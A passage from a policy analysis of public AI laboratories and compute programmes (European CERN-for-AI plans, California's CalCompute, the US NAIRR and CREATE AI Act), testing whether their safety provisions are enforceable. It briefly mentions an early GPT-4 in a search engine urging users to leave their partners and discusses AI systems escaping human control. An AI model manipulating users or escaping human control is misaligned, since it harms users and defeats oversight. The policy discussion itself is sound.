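Safety is not one of the questions, and including it could change the ranking. Importing models from OpenAI or Anthropic fails on both public value and sovereignty, while funding a national laboratory passes on both. Yet the imported model may well have had more safety testing than the national laboratory's. Importing open models also does fairly well, although nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. The omission is a little surprising because Tan wrote the paper with a grant from the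 Future of Life Institute, a charity known for its work on catastrophic risks from AI.

Under the proposal, the company's managers would make commercial decisions "based on customer needs, not political favor". This is meant to prevent the kind of interference that has damaged other European projects, but it would also make it harder for a government to delay a release. The proposal includes a structured shutdown if the company fails to grow or deliver, but a dangerous model that sold well would not trigger it.

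An appendix describes an option much closer to a mandate. Each country could choose to run its part of the company as a public utility, like an electricity network. A regulator would let the utility earn a fixed rate of return on its infrastructure, mainly its computing clusters. Independent auditors, funded by a small charge on the utility's revenue, would check its models for robustness, bias and risk of misuse. The regulator could also refuse to allow a return on new infrastructure unless the utility met certain conditions.

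That last power would be a good sanction because it costs money without shutting anything down. But the condition Tan and colleagues suggest is "open-weights releases or independent audits", so a utility might satisfy it by publishing an unaudited model. A return on infrastructure also rewards building more of it, which is an odd incentive for a laboratory that may need to hold back. The whole arrangement is optional too, so a country could join the company and leave out the audits.

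### Can a laboratory without shareholders afford to wait?

The main safety argument for these laboratories is that companies in a race will keep choosing speed over safety, as their past conduct suggests. Juijn and colleagues recall that Microsoft released an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, where it urged users to leave their partners. OpenAI promised computing power to a team working on how to control much more capable AI, failed to provide it and later disbanded the team.

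A public laboratory would be "research-driven, not profit-driven". Juijn and colleagues think it could divide its computing power among three to ten research programmes, including some that companies neglect because of the risk of failure. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept only about a tenth of programmes succeeding.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar argument in a 2023 article on catastrophic risk. He called for publicly funded non-profit laboratories in several countries to work on safe AI and on defences against systems that escape human control. Non-profit status would keep out commercial pressure, and having several laboratories would avoid concentrating power in one. Tan and colleagues cite the article when they say that a consortium is better than a single national champion, partly for reasons of AI safety. They adopt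 his point about spreading power but don't require their company to do this safety research.

All this is a good argument for funding different research but a weaker one for expecting caution, because an institution can wait only if its funders can. Juijn and colleagues suggest that EU countries could borrow the money together, in which case the laboratory would have to be designed to pay for itself. They also suggest a shareholder system to divide the benefits among the members, so the laboratory might still have shareholders, in the form of governments with voters to satisfy.

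The release scheme makes this worse. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that the laboratory could offer a model too dangerous to hand over through its own service, and earn more from it than the research programmes cost. Member countries could share the surplus, so ministers voting on whether to release such a model would also be voting on their countries' income.

CAIRNE's design avoids most of this problem. A treaty would guarantee the money for decades and no company could contribute, so the laboratory could spend two years on a safety problem while its rivals released products. But Hoos and Irgens want it to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, and they describe Europe as a "vassal" of a few American companies. Governments that joined for that reason would not like to fall behind during those two years. CERN's physicists have faced less of this pressure because they had no commercial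 competitors.

Tan and colleagues regard freedom from commercial pressure as a defect. They criticize research consortia, including the CERN for AI proposals, for having the "wrong incentives for product", and complain that publicly funded laboratories produce models that hardly anyone uses. They want the survival of the company they propose to depend on competing with ChatGPT and Claude. They may be right about what it takes to win users, but freedom from commercial pressure is the main reason to expect a public laboratory to be more careful than OpenAI, and their company would give it up.

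A more extreme plan shows that public control can also work against caution. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a $15 billion laboratory that member states would govern together, with strict review of its code and special oversight for dangerous model weights. Its promoters accept that the members might decide to substantially relax their protections against loss of control, or even to release a superintelligence on purpose, if they judged that best for humanity. A vote among states would make such a decision more legitimate but wouldn't make the system easier to control.

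### Another competitor, in a hurry

A new laboratory could also make the existing race worse. If companies cut corners because they fear being overtaken, as Juijn and colleagues believe, a rival with €30 billion gives them another reason to do so.

They reply that the EU should use the laboratory to back neglected approaches rather than try to beat American companies at their current methods. If companies keep releasing good open models, the laboratory could build on those and spend its money on safety and applications instead of repeating the training.

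A problem arises if open models become dangerous. Juijn and colleagues say that governments should then restrict their release, and that the laboratory would have to develop the next generation of closed models itself. It would therefore enter the frontier race just when frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon. It would also have the hardware to compete, since each of its five campuses would be large enough to train models like those the leading companies were developing at the time.

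Proponents also hope for a "race to the top", in which the laboratory sets a standard for companies to match, as in the public-option argument. Here the argument also requires the laboratory to stay near the frontier. Otherwise, companies can dismiss its precautions as practical only for a slower competitor.

Finally, they repeat the common argument that regulation has limits, and add that a model its developer keeps off the European market can still help someone attack a European hospital. That is true, but a European laboratory wouldn't stop that developer either. A better reason to build one is that it might produce a defence against the attack.

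The pressure to move quickly comes from the proposals themselves. Juijn and colleagues warn that this "might be the EU's last chance to catch up". Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one", although it may not take on the most advanced models until later. Staff would learn in the early years that success means delivering useful products, and would then have to become cautious as the risks grew.

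Petropoulos and colleagues offer a decent answer to this, a plan agreed in advance that adds new checks whenever AI reaches certain levels of ability. Politicians would find it easier to accept a strict rule about a hypothetical model than to write one when a finished model is waiting for release and a rival has just announced its own. They could presumably amend the plan, but they would have to do it openly.

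Juijn and colleagues also say that if Europe turned out to be too late, the laboratory could recover most of its infrastructure spending by renting its chips to companies and academics. They mean this to reassure taxpayers, but it also helps with safety, because stopping is easier when most of the money can be recovered. The safety benefit would depend on who rented the chips, since a renter could use them to train the model that the laboratory had decided not to train.

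### A target for spies

Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that putting Europe's best researchers and most capable models in a few places would attract thieves, and they propose two levels of security. Most research would be fairly open. Dangerous models and sensitive work would be kept at the higher level, with restricted access to weights, inspections of the data centres and occasional integrity tests for staff.

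They measure this protection on a five-level scale from RAND, an American think tank. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 should stop most of the routine operations of leading cyber powers, and level 5 should stop most of those powers' top-priority operations. The upper tier would use levels 3 and 4, and might later use level 5.

Juijn and colleagues expect attackers with budgets of roughly $1 million to $10 million, which looks too low. A hostile state would surely spend more than that to steal the model from a €30 billion project meant to change the balance of power in AI. If it succeeded, it would get the model without the safety framework, and European taxpayers would have paid for the training.

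Their best reply is that companies are no safer. They note that Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that its security was far from enough to keep state attackers away from its model weights. But unless the new laboratory replaced a company, it would add to the existing risk of theft from companies.

Security also conflicts with the movement of researchers in and out of the laboratory, which is the feature of CERN that CAIRNE likes best. Hoos and Irgens want researchers to come from all over Europe, stay for a while and take what they learn back to their universities and companies. This is excellent for ordinary research, but if the work involves a model that can find weaknesses in power grids, sensitive knowledge would steadily leave with them. Petropoulos and colleagues deal with the conflict by splitting the institution. Outside partners would do much of the open research in their own countries,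 while permanent teams would handle sensitive projects in secure buildings. The Airbus plan has no such central site, because each country's company would own and run its own versions of the models. Bengio's several laboratories would face a similar problem. Both designs protect against concentrated power but leave more sites to secure.

### What governments have paid for

In February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised €20 billion of EU money for InvestAI, a partnership she likened to CERN. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reported that Max Reddel, a co-author of both reports from the Centre for Future Generations, called the sum "very promising". It also reported that Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's scientific computing centre, wanted the EU to make better use of its existing supercomputing partnership.

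Hoos and Irgens say that the Commission has since founded nothing like a CERN for AI. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* traces their argument to a CAIRNE report of December 2025. The Commission has compared both its gigafactories and a programme for AI in science to CERN. Hoos and Irgens describe the programme as largely a bundle of research grants. Neither is an independent laboratory with a treaty, and neither gives a board of scientists and politicians the power to halt a training run.

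The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* warns that RAISE, the EU's flagship initiative for AI in science, could become "everything and nothing at once" for lack of focus. The think tank wants the EU to make RAISE an independent institution, with a central hub for foundational research and a network of programmes across the continent.

The other plans started with much less. In August 2025, Tan and colleagues proposed that ten people build a first product in three months. The Global Public Benefit AI Lab needs at least $15 billion, but in 2024 its promoters were seeking early investments of $50,000 to $300,000.

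Britain has funded a smaller programme that better fits the argument for patience. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, and Bengio joined as scientific director. Juijn and colleagues describe the aim as making it mathematically impossible for an AI system to behave outside specified limits. The researchers may well fail, but they don't have to outperform ChatGPT in the meantime, and the programme costs less than 1 percent of what a CERN for AI would.

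## California's CalCompute: safety as a purpose written into law

Unlike those proposed laboratories, CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster in California, is written into law, and the law uses the word "safe". State senator Scott Wiener included the cluster in two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

Both bills are better known for their rules on companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each bill has a short section on the cluster. The first draft made safety research one of the cluster's two main purposes. The signed law uses "safe" as one of four adjectives for the AI that the cluster should advance.

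### How the wording changed

Wiener's original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create CalCompute. The cluster's "primary focus" was both research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models and "fostering equitable innovation". The consultants also had to plan a process for judging which uses were appropriate, what harm they might cause and how to reduce it.

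Most of this was gone by August 2024, when both houses passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The new text required a framework for a cluster to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The bill was vetoed, but Wiener reused the wording in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is now law.

| | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
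|---|---|---|---|
| Where safety appears | A research task within the "primary focus" | A description of the AI to be advanced | Same as August 2024 |
| Who plans the cluster | Consultants | A 14-member consortium | A 14-member consortium with seats reserved for particular groups |
| Rules on use | A process for choosing projects, and another for judging uses and reducing harm | A process for choosing users and projects | Same as August 2024 |
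| Reports to the Legislature | Every year | Once, by 1 January 2026 | Once, by 1 January 2027 |
| Customer checks at large private clusters | Yes | Yes | None |
| When the CalCompute section takes effect | After an appropriation in a budget act | Same as February 2024 | After an appropriation in a budget act or another measure |

Legislators can check whether a research task is being carried out. If CalCompute had spent two years running weather models and done almost no AI safety research, the annual reports should have shown it. The task was still fairly weak, because it shared the "primary focus" with innovation and had no minimum share of computing time. The CERN for AI plan's quota for foundational research would be harder to evade.

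The later wording is much harder to check. Under it, the framework should advance safe AI, "at a minimum", by fostering research and innovation that benefits the public and by giving more people access to computing power. Neither has to involve safety, since research on drought-resistant crops would satisfy the first requirement as well as research on controlling AI would. A consortium could meet both requirements with a framework that never discussed dangerous models, and it would be hard to show that it had broken the law.

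Wider access can help safety, since academics need large computers to study large models, but it also makes misuse easier. Which effect is stronger depends on who gets the computing time and what they do with it, and the law leaves both to the consortium.

The new wording has some merit because it covers the development of AI as well as its deployment and isn't limited to large models. An operator could also cite a general aim of safe AI when refusing a dangerous project, whereas a research focus has little bearing on the cluster's other users. But the February text already included a process for judging uses, so the change made a required safeguard optional.

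The bills don't explain the change, but access was the main concern by the following spring, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) set out the case for the cluster. The analysis quoted a newspaper report that Meta was seeking 350,000 specialised chips while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. According to the same report, industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and academics three. A cluster reserved mainly for research on safe deployment would have done little for most of the academics who lacked computing power.

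Wiener kept describing the cluster in the old terms. In his statement in that analysis, he promised that it would "conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large models, and he repeated this in September 2025. The Assembly's summary for the final vote, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gave the cluster's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". The bill put to that vote required neither safety research nor safety testing. A press release that month, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, was closer to the bill's text in calling the cluster industrial policy and infrastructure for startups and researchers.

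California courts sometimes consult legislative analyses when a statute is unclear, so a future operator could cite these descriptions to defend using computing time for safety tests. They would be much less useful to someone trying to force an unwilling operator to run the tests.

### What the law requires

The CalCompute provisions are in section 11546.8 of the state's Government Code. Once the Legislature provides money, state officials appoint 14 unpaid members to a consortium within the Government Operations Agency. The consortium designs the framework, and the agency must send its report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. Building the cluster would require a further decision and much more money.

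The agency's secretary chooses eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly chooses three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee chooses three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. SB 53 reserves no seat for an expert in AI safety, although the secretary could choose one as a technology expert. SB 1047 would have reserved such a seat on a separate board overseeing the rules for private developers, along with seats for experts on weapons of mass destruction and on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but SB 53 has no such board.

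The report must cover seven subjects:

1. the computing infrastructure that California already has
2. the cost of the cluster and possible sources of funding
3. its governance and operation
4. rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects
5. the state's technology workforce
6. partnerships and contracts with outside organisations
7. ways to give priority to existing public-sector workers

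The list mentions the workforce twice but doesn't mention safety. The section also requires the consortium to follow labour law, and labour organisations get three seats, so the drafters evidently knew how to turn a concern into specific requirements. The consortium could still address safety in its chapters on governance or rules for use, for example by recommending that users test certain models before releasing them, but it could also limit those chapters to budgets and waiting lists.

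Two other provisions affect how much control the state would have. The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted" platform with its own expert staff, so the operator wouldn't need a supplier's help to cut off a user. The consortium must also make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California. The state constitution gives the university considerable independence, so legislators who wanted strict safety rules might have to attach them to its funding. The university could also accept private donations for the cluster, and the section sets no conditions on donors. An AI company could help pay for machines that outside researchers use to test its models.

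As a safety mandate, the section does badly on all four questions. It requires the consortium and the agency to produce a plan, but it sets no safety duties for the university that might run the cluster or the researchers who would use it. The Legislature would notice if the plan didn't arrive, but nobody is assigned to judge whether it would make AI safer. The section also sets no penalty. The consortium would no longer exist by the time anyone used the cluster, so it couldn't object if the operator ignored its advice.

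### Where the enforceable duties are

SB 53's enforceable safety duties are in a different part of the Act. Large private developers of frontier models must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. These duties fall on whoever trains the model, so lending out computing time doesn't trigger them.

The two parts of the Act also have different histories. When the Judiciary Committee considered the bill in April 2025, it consisted of the CalCompute provisions and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July 2025 version, which also includes duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Later amendments weakened some of these duties, but the aim of the CalCompute section stayed the same throughout.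 People who hear that California's AI safety law provides for a public cluster could easily assume that the safety duties apply to the cluster.

SB 1047 came a little closer to regulating public compute. It would have required operators of very large clusters to check any customer who used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered. In the February version, an operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and keep the records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to shut everything down quickly in an emergency. The version that passed set fines of up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation and $100,000 for later ones.

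This was a proper mandate for computing centres, but it probably wouldn't have applied to CalCompute. The duty fell on a "person", which the bill defined with a list of private bodies ending in "any other nongovernmental organization", so a cluster run by the state or its university would seem to be exempt. CalCompute might also have been too small, because the duty covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. A cluster that fast could perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the bill's rules for developers began, in about 12 days.

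SB 53 dropped the customer checks. The consortium could easily revive them for CalCompute, since people applying for public computing time would presumably have to give their names and describe their projects anyway. But checks that apply only to enormous training runs would miss much misuse. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, so a public cluster would need some rule for small jobs too.

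### No sign of money, members or a report

The whole CalCompute section takes effect only when the Legislature appropriates money for it. In 2025, the Government Operations Agency estimated that the first step, creating the consortium and producing its report, would cost $2.5 million, mostly for contractors and staff, but it couldn't break the figure down. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations also expected an unknown but potentially significant cost to the University of California if it had to run the cluster.

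State records suggest that CalCompute had not received its funding by the spring of 2026. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 23 April, includes one request for carrying out SB 53. The request would give the Department of Technology one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, whose work would include reviewing the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The agenda has separate items for the Government Operations Agency, but none for CalCompute.

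The agenda shows what the governor requested, not what the Legislature approved, so legislators could have added the money later. But new funding would have been difficult to get that year. The same agenda includes a $4 million education programme that the governor wanted to fund within the Government Operations Agency. The Legislature's own fiscal analysts recommended rejecting it, partly because the state expected deficits in later years.

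The UC CalCompute Coalition, an independent group of University of California students, alumni and staff, was campaigning for the appropriation in May 2026. The group wrote in *What the Consortium Does* that nobody had yet appointed the consortium and that nobody could without the money. California keeps a public register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, and its entry for CalCompute, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still had no filing date in August.

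The section had therefore probably still not taken effect in early December 2026, though these records can't rule out a late appropriation. Even with one, a new consortium would have had only weeks to write a report that the law had originally allowed more than a year to prepare. If the money never came, missing the deadline wouldn't break the law, because the duty to report would never have taken effect.

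The state's universities have been considering other ways to get computing power. On 28 November 2026, KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reported that the community colleges were asking the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California was considering something similar but had made no formal proposal. Supporters told reporters that the plans would save money and avoid data security risks. This idea of safety is narrower and more practical than the one in Wiener's first draft.

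### What supporters propose on access and misuse

CalCompute's supporters have said much more about why the public needs a cluster than about what its users should be forbidden to do. The UC CalCompute Coalition argues in *What Is CalCompute?* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the world's cloud market, and that the cost of training a leading model, $80–100 million by its estimate, excludes universities and charities. It compares CalCompute to the postal service. The coalition's partners include Encode and Secure AI, which work on AI policy and safety, as well as groups concerned with economic power and workers.

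The UC CalCompute Coalition lists AI safety among the suitable backgrounds for the consortium's four technology experts, alongside computing infrastructure, machine learning and open-source development. However, the secretary could fill all four seats without choosing anyone from the safety field. In May 2026, the coalition's *Coalition Research* listed its work on governance and rules for use as still in progress.

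One of its opinion articles argues instead that the 2026 conflict with Iran turned commercial data centres into military targets and made a public cluster more urgent. That argument is about physical security, and a public data centre could be attacked too. Another article by a supporter proposes using CalCompute to connect the agencies that deal with military veterans in the Los Angeles justice system. If that meant pooling court and medical records, the most important safety rules would be about privacy, and testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would be irrelevant.

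The most direct questions about misuse come from a non-profit organisation that is also called CalCompute and shares a website with the coalition. It planned to ask who may use the cluster and for what, whether someone could use it maliciously, and which safeguards should apply to work run on it. It also wanted to study how open-weight models might be used to harm the public on the state's machines, and to prevent a small group from gaining control of the cluster. The February 2024 draft would have required the state's consultants to answer similar questions.

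The organisation sought $3,700 for AI tools and $10,000 for computing time for this work. It aimed to finish its recommendations on governance and use by October 2026 and deliver a full report by the state's deadline. SB 53 assigns the report it calls for to the state's consortium, although the organisation's funding appeal presents its own report as that one. A future consortium or the university could adopt the group's recommendations. Until one of them did, a researcher who ignored the recommendations would face no penalty.

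## The US National AI Research Resource: safety as a research subject and a matter for user training

The federal government already runs a programme that gives outside researchers computing power for AI, something California has only planned. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has supported over 800 research projects since January 2024, but it still has no law of its own, although members of Congress have been drafting one since 2023. Under some drafts, officials would audit research for safety, which goes much further than California's purpose clause. Neither the Senate's current bill nor the House bill, as amended in committee in June 2026, includes these audits.

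### How the resource works

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pool of computers, data and models that belong to other organisations. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads it. By September 2025, 14 other agencies and 28 private partners were contributing computing time, datasets, AI models, licensed software and expertise, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the programme. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners.

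Researchers apply through the programme's website for a share of a particular resource. Support teams manage the review of applications, allocate the resources and keep a database of the projects. Companies' technical representatives are directly involved in allocating what their companies have donated. This is practical, because Microsoft, for example, knows what its own cloud can handle, but it could hinder safety research. A team that wanted to test whether OpenAI's models help people make weapons might depend on OpenAI for free access to the models.

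In 2020, Congress ordered a task force to plan the resource. Its 12 members, drawn equally from universities, government and private organisations, started work in June 2021. The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources.

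Congress didn't authorise the full programme, and the government started with a pilot instead. MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act* traces the pilot to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, and his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended building a permanent organisation to run it.

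| Date | Stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Task force publishes its plan | $2.6 billion proposed |
| January 2024 | Pilot begins | Resources from agencies and companies |
| September 2025 | NSF invites bids for an operations centre | Over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states |
| September 2026 | NSF announces the centre | Over 800 projects, with "thousands of innovators and students" |

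NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will run the website, bring the contributed resources together, and train and support users. It won't buy the main computers or do research of its own.

### Safeguards in the original plan

The task force gave the resource four goals: to spur innovation, bring in a wider range of people, increase research capacity and "advance trustworthy AI". The executive summary mentions AI safety once, alongside auditing and bias reduction, in a list of research fields that wider access could help.

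The plan's safeguards mostly concerned data and rights. An ethics board would help the operator develop criteria for judging proposed research, but only on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Users would have to take regular training on the same subjects. The plan would divide the computers into an open zone and a secure one with extra controls for legally protected data, such as medical records.

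The task force also recommended the "Five Safes", a framework developed for managing confidential data that covers safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. A "safe output" is a result that doesn't reveal anyone's personal information. The framework doesn't address what someone might do with a dangerous model.

The omission is understandable, since the task force finished its work within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few people expected university researchers to handle dangerous models. The plan did include the most useful part of a safety regime, a review before anyone gets computing time. Adding questions about misuse to an existing review is much easier than persuading researchers to accept a new one.

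### What the new operator has to do

When the pilot began, the NSF listed safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of the first research themes, along with uses of AI in health care and in environmental and infrastructure sustainability. By September 2025, the agency had reworded the fourth of the task force's goals as "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust".

The new goal is in some ways better than the old one. Interpretability is a real field of safety research, and a reviewer can tell whether a project belongs to it, whereas applicants can call almost any project trustworthy. But little in the call for bids would make the operator pursue the new goal.

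The operator must develop measures of success tied to all four goals. NSF's suggested measures include numbers of users, geographic reach, patents, start-ups, jobs and papers at leading AI conferences. None of them measures interpretability, security or trust. An operator could add its own, such as the share of computing time spent on interpretability research, but a survey asking whether users trust the website could also meet the requirement.

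The agency also set six criteria for judging the bids, in addition to those it uses for all proposals. They cover the bidder's strategy, leadership, division of roles, organisation, budget and milestones. A detailed plan for spotting dangerous research would have given a bidder no particular advantage.

Most of the task force's safeguards are missing from the operator's listed duties or appear in a weaker form:

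- **Review of applications:** within a year, the operator must propose how it will take over the review and allocation of resources. The call doesn't say what reviewers should look for.
- **Ethics board:** the operator must set up a forum where users share advice and elect a chair. The NSF "may" form an advisory board for the whole programme.
- **Secure zone:** the call mentions secure environments for sensitive data among the pilot's demonstration projects, but running one isn't among the new centre's duties.
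- **Training:** the operator will train users, but the call doesn't require a course on safety, privacy or ethics.

Security has received more attention than safety. The operator must set security requirements for users, partners and resources, and its leaders need experience in cybersecurity and research security, which here mostly means guarding against foreign governments that want to exploit American research. These are proper duties, but they protect the resource from its users and outsiders and don't address harm to the public from what users build.

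The NSF will review the operator's performance after 24 months, and the result will affect how much money the operator gets for the rest of the five-year award. This answers two of the four questions that distinguish a safety mandate from a mere mention of safety, because someone checks whether the operator keeps its commitments and a breach has consequences. But the operator could miss every opportunity to prevent misuse and still pass the review, as long as it launched the website on time and met its other milestones.

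The duties may be modest partly because of money. The award is worth up to $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. The task force thought an operator would need $55–65 million a year, though for a much larger programme. Auditing hundreds of projects takes specialists, and the centre will have to pay for its website, user support and outreach first.

### How much safety research gets done

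It is hard to establish how much safety research the pilot has supported. When NSF invited bids, it said that the pilot had sped up work in fields "from agriculture and drug discovery to cybersecurity and education". Of these, cybersecurity is the closest to AI safety, but it could mean using AI to protect an ordinary network. The announcement of the operations centre a year later doesn't mention safety research.

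Neither announcement gives the share of computing time that went to safety projects. The pilot's website lists its awards with the researchers' names and project summaries, so an outsider could count the safety projects. That count would be a poor measure of the share, because one project might use a thousand times as much computing power as another. It would also depend on the definition of safety, since research on making a medical model more accurate could reasonably be included or left out.

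A research theme chosen by officials can also disappear when the officials change. Government Executive reports that the NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. Some of the cancelled grants funded work on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings. These grants provided money rather than computing time, but the NSF manages both. Congress has considered a legal duty to support safety research, which would make that research harder to cancel.

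### Six versions of a law

The safety wording in the proposed law, the CREATE AI Act, has changed with almost every version. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the first version in July 2023. The U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) also includes the replacement text that a Senate committee sent to the full Senate in December 2024. Neither version became law before that Congress ended.

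Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, started again in March 2025 with the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2385* (2025). The same four senators followed in April 2026 with a much shorter bill, S. 4441, the U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026). In early June, Obernolte included the resource as section 423 of a long discussion draft, the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Three weeks later, he offered a replacement for H.R. 2385, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026).

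| Version | Safety in the purpose | Safety review and audit | Priority for safety projects | Safety in user training | Way to report concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 2023 | "Safe, reliable, and trustworthy" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senate committee, 2024 | "Trustworthy" only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| H.R. 2385, March 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S. 4441, April 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
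| Section 423, June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| House committee, June 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The first column, which covers the resource's purpose, matters least. The 2023 bill listed advancing "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and development as one purpose of the resource. H.R. 2385 replaced this with stimulating "cutting-edge research" and the "strategic development" of AI capabilities. The change shows what the sponsors thought would win votes in 2025, but the old wording, like CalCompute's adjectives, wouldn't have required anyone to do anything. H.R. 2385 kept the operative provisions of the 2023 bill almost intact, so comparing only the opening lines would have made the new bill seem much weaker than it was.

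#### The audit

The most important clause is the one on review and audit. In the 2023 version, the head of the NAIRR office at the NSF would have to establish three things, working through the operator:

1. requirements for users
2. a process for reviewing applications
3. a process for auditing both the resources and the research done with them

All three would cover the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems developed with the resource, along with privacy, ethics and civil rights. They would apply to a researcher's model as well as the data that went into it. Officials could have used the clause to require a test for dangerous abilities before a model's release.

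This clause is the closest any of the six texts comes to a safety mandate, and it answers most of the four questions. Named officials would have to write the rules, and auditors would check whether researchers followed them. The office would assess the operator every year and replace it if its work was unsatisfactory. The clause doesn't set a penalty for a researcher who fails an audit, but the office could include one in its requirements, such as a ban on further use.

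The clause's main weakness is that it lets the office decide what the clause requires. The bill does not define "safety", and the office could comply with a form asking applicants whether they had considered it. The operator would also be auditing projects that it wanted to present to Congress as successes.

The 2023 text, H.R. 2385 and section 423 would also require the office to set up ways for staff, researchers and members of the public to report breaches of its guidance on scientific integrity, anonymously if they wish. The guidance would have to cover the effects of research done on the resource, so a student could report a supervisor who was using it to train a dangerous model.

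#### Priority for safety projects

The same three texts would require the office to consider whether a project related to safety or the other listed topics, and to put such projects first when there wasn't enough computing time for everyone. The office would also have to ensure that they received "a significant percentage" of the total each year.

As with CalCompute's aims, the office could meet this quota without supporting any work on AI safety, because the percentage applies to the whole list of topics, which ends with "other topics that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest". "Significant" could also mean 5 percent or 50. The plan for a CERN for AI at least gives a number, although its quota for foundational research has a similar gap.

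The Senate committee's replacement text removed the priority but would have required the office to list the projects that used the resource in a public annual report. That would have helped outsiders check how the resource was used. S. 4441 still requires an annual report but doesn't say what it should contain.

#### Section 423

The discussion draft is the only text that makes safety more prominent than the version before it. It removes privacy, ethics and trustworthiness from the clauses on audits, priority and training, leaving "safety and security". Safety research would no longer share its priority for computing time with ethics research, but it would still share it with other work in the public interest. The draft also has officials review donated resources for safety and security, rather than for ethics and privacy as in H.R. 2385.

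One drawback is that the audit could miss a project that used medical records carelessly, because it might raise no question about the safety of an AI system. Privacy law would still apply, but the programme's own reviewers would have less reason to check for this.

Audits would matter more under this draft, because it would open the resource to more companies. Any private firm under seven years old with fewer than 500 employees could apply. Anthropic would have qualified in early 2023, when it was already building some of the world's most capable models. The programme could also accept cash from private companies, so auditors might have to examine a model from a firm that helps fund it.

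#### What the House committee left

The House Science Committee's text removes the audit, the review of applications, the priority and the reporting system. It keeps training and a review of contributed resources. The committee approved the text by voice vote, with a summary saying that it "makes conforming and technical changes to the bill", which is a poor description of the changes to safety provisions.

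The training would cover "privacy, ethics, civil rights and civil liberties, safety, and trustworthiness", which restores the civil rights topics that H.R. 2385 had dropped. Training is worthwhile because many researchers have never considered how someone might misuse their model, and an hour on the subject could persuade a few of them not to publish a risky one. But it only works on people who mean well. The text doesn't require users to complete the course before they get access, although the task force's plan for compulsory training implied that they would have to. The duty to provide the training falls on an operator that the NSF "may" appoint.

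The NSF must review contributed data, models and computers for concerns about safety, among other things, "pursuant to section 5603". But that section covers who may use the resource, open-source software, fees and research security, and has no safety standard. The drafters may have cut the safety rules from section 5603 and forgotten to remove the reference. The NSF could still write its own policy, since the clause requires it to establish one, but it would have no guidance on what to include.

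S. 4441 doesn't mention safety at all. It keeps an application process but doesn't specify what reviewers should look for. It also keeps a duty to follow federal policy on research security, requires an official to oversee compliance, and requires the NSF to keep out anyone who works for certain foreign governments.

Every version has a rule of this kind, much firmer than its rules on safety. The House committee's text bars organisations that operate in a "foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Read literally, it could exclude an American university with a campus in such a country. Congress can evidently set strict conditions for users of public compute when it is worried enough about the harm.

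### Where the bills stand

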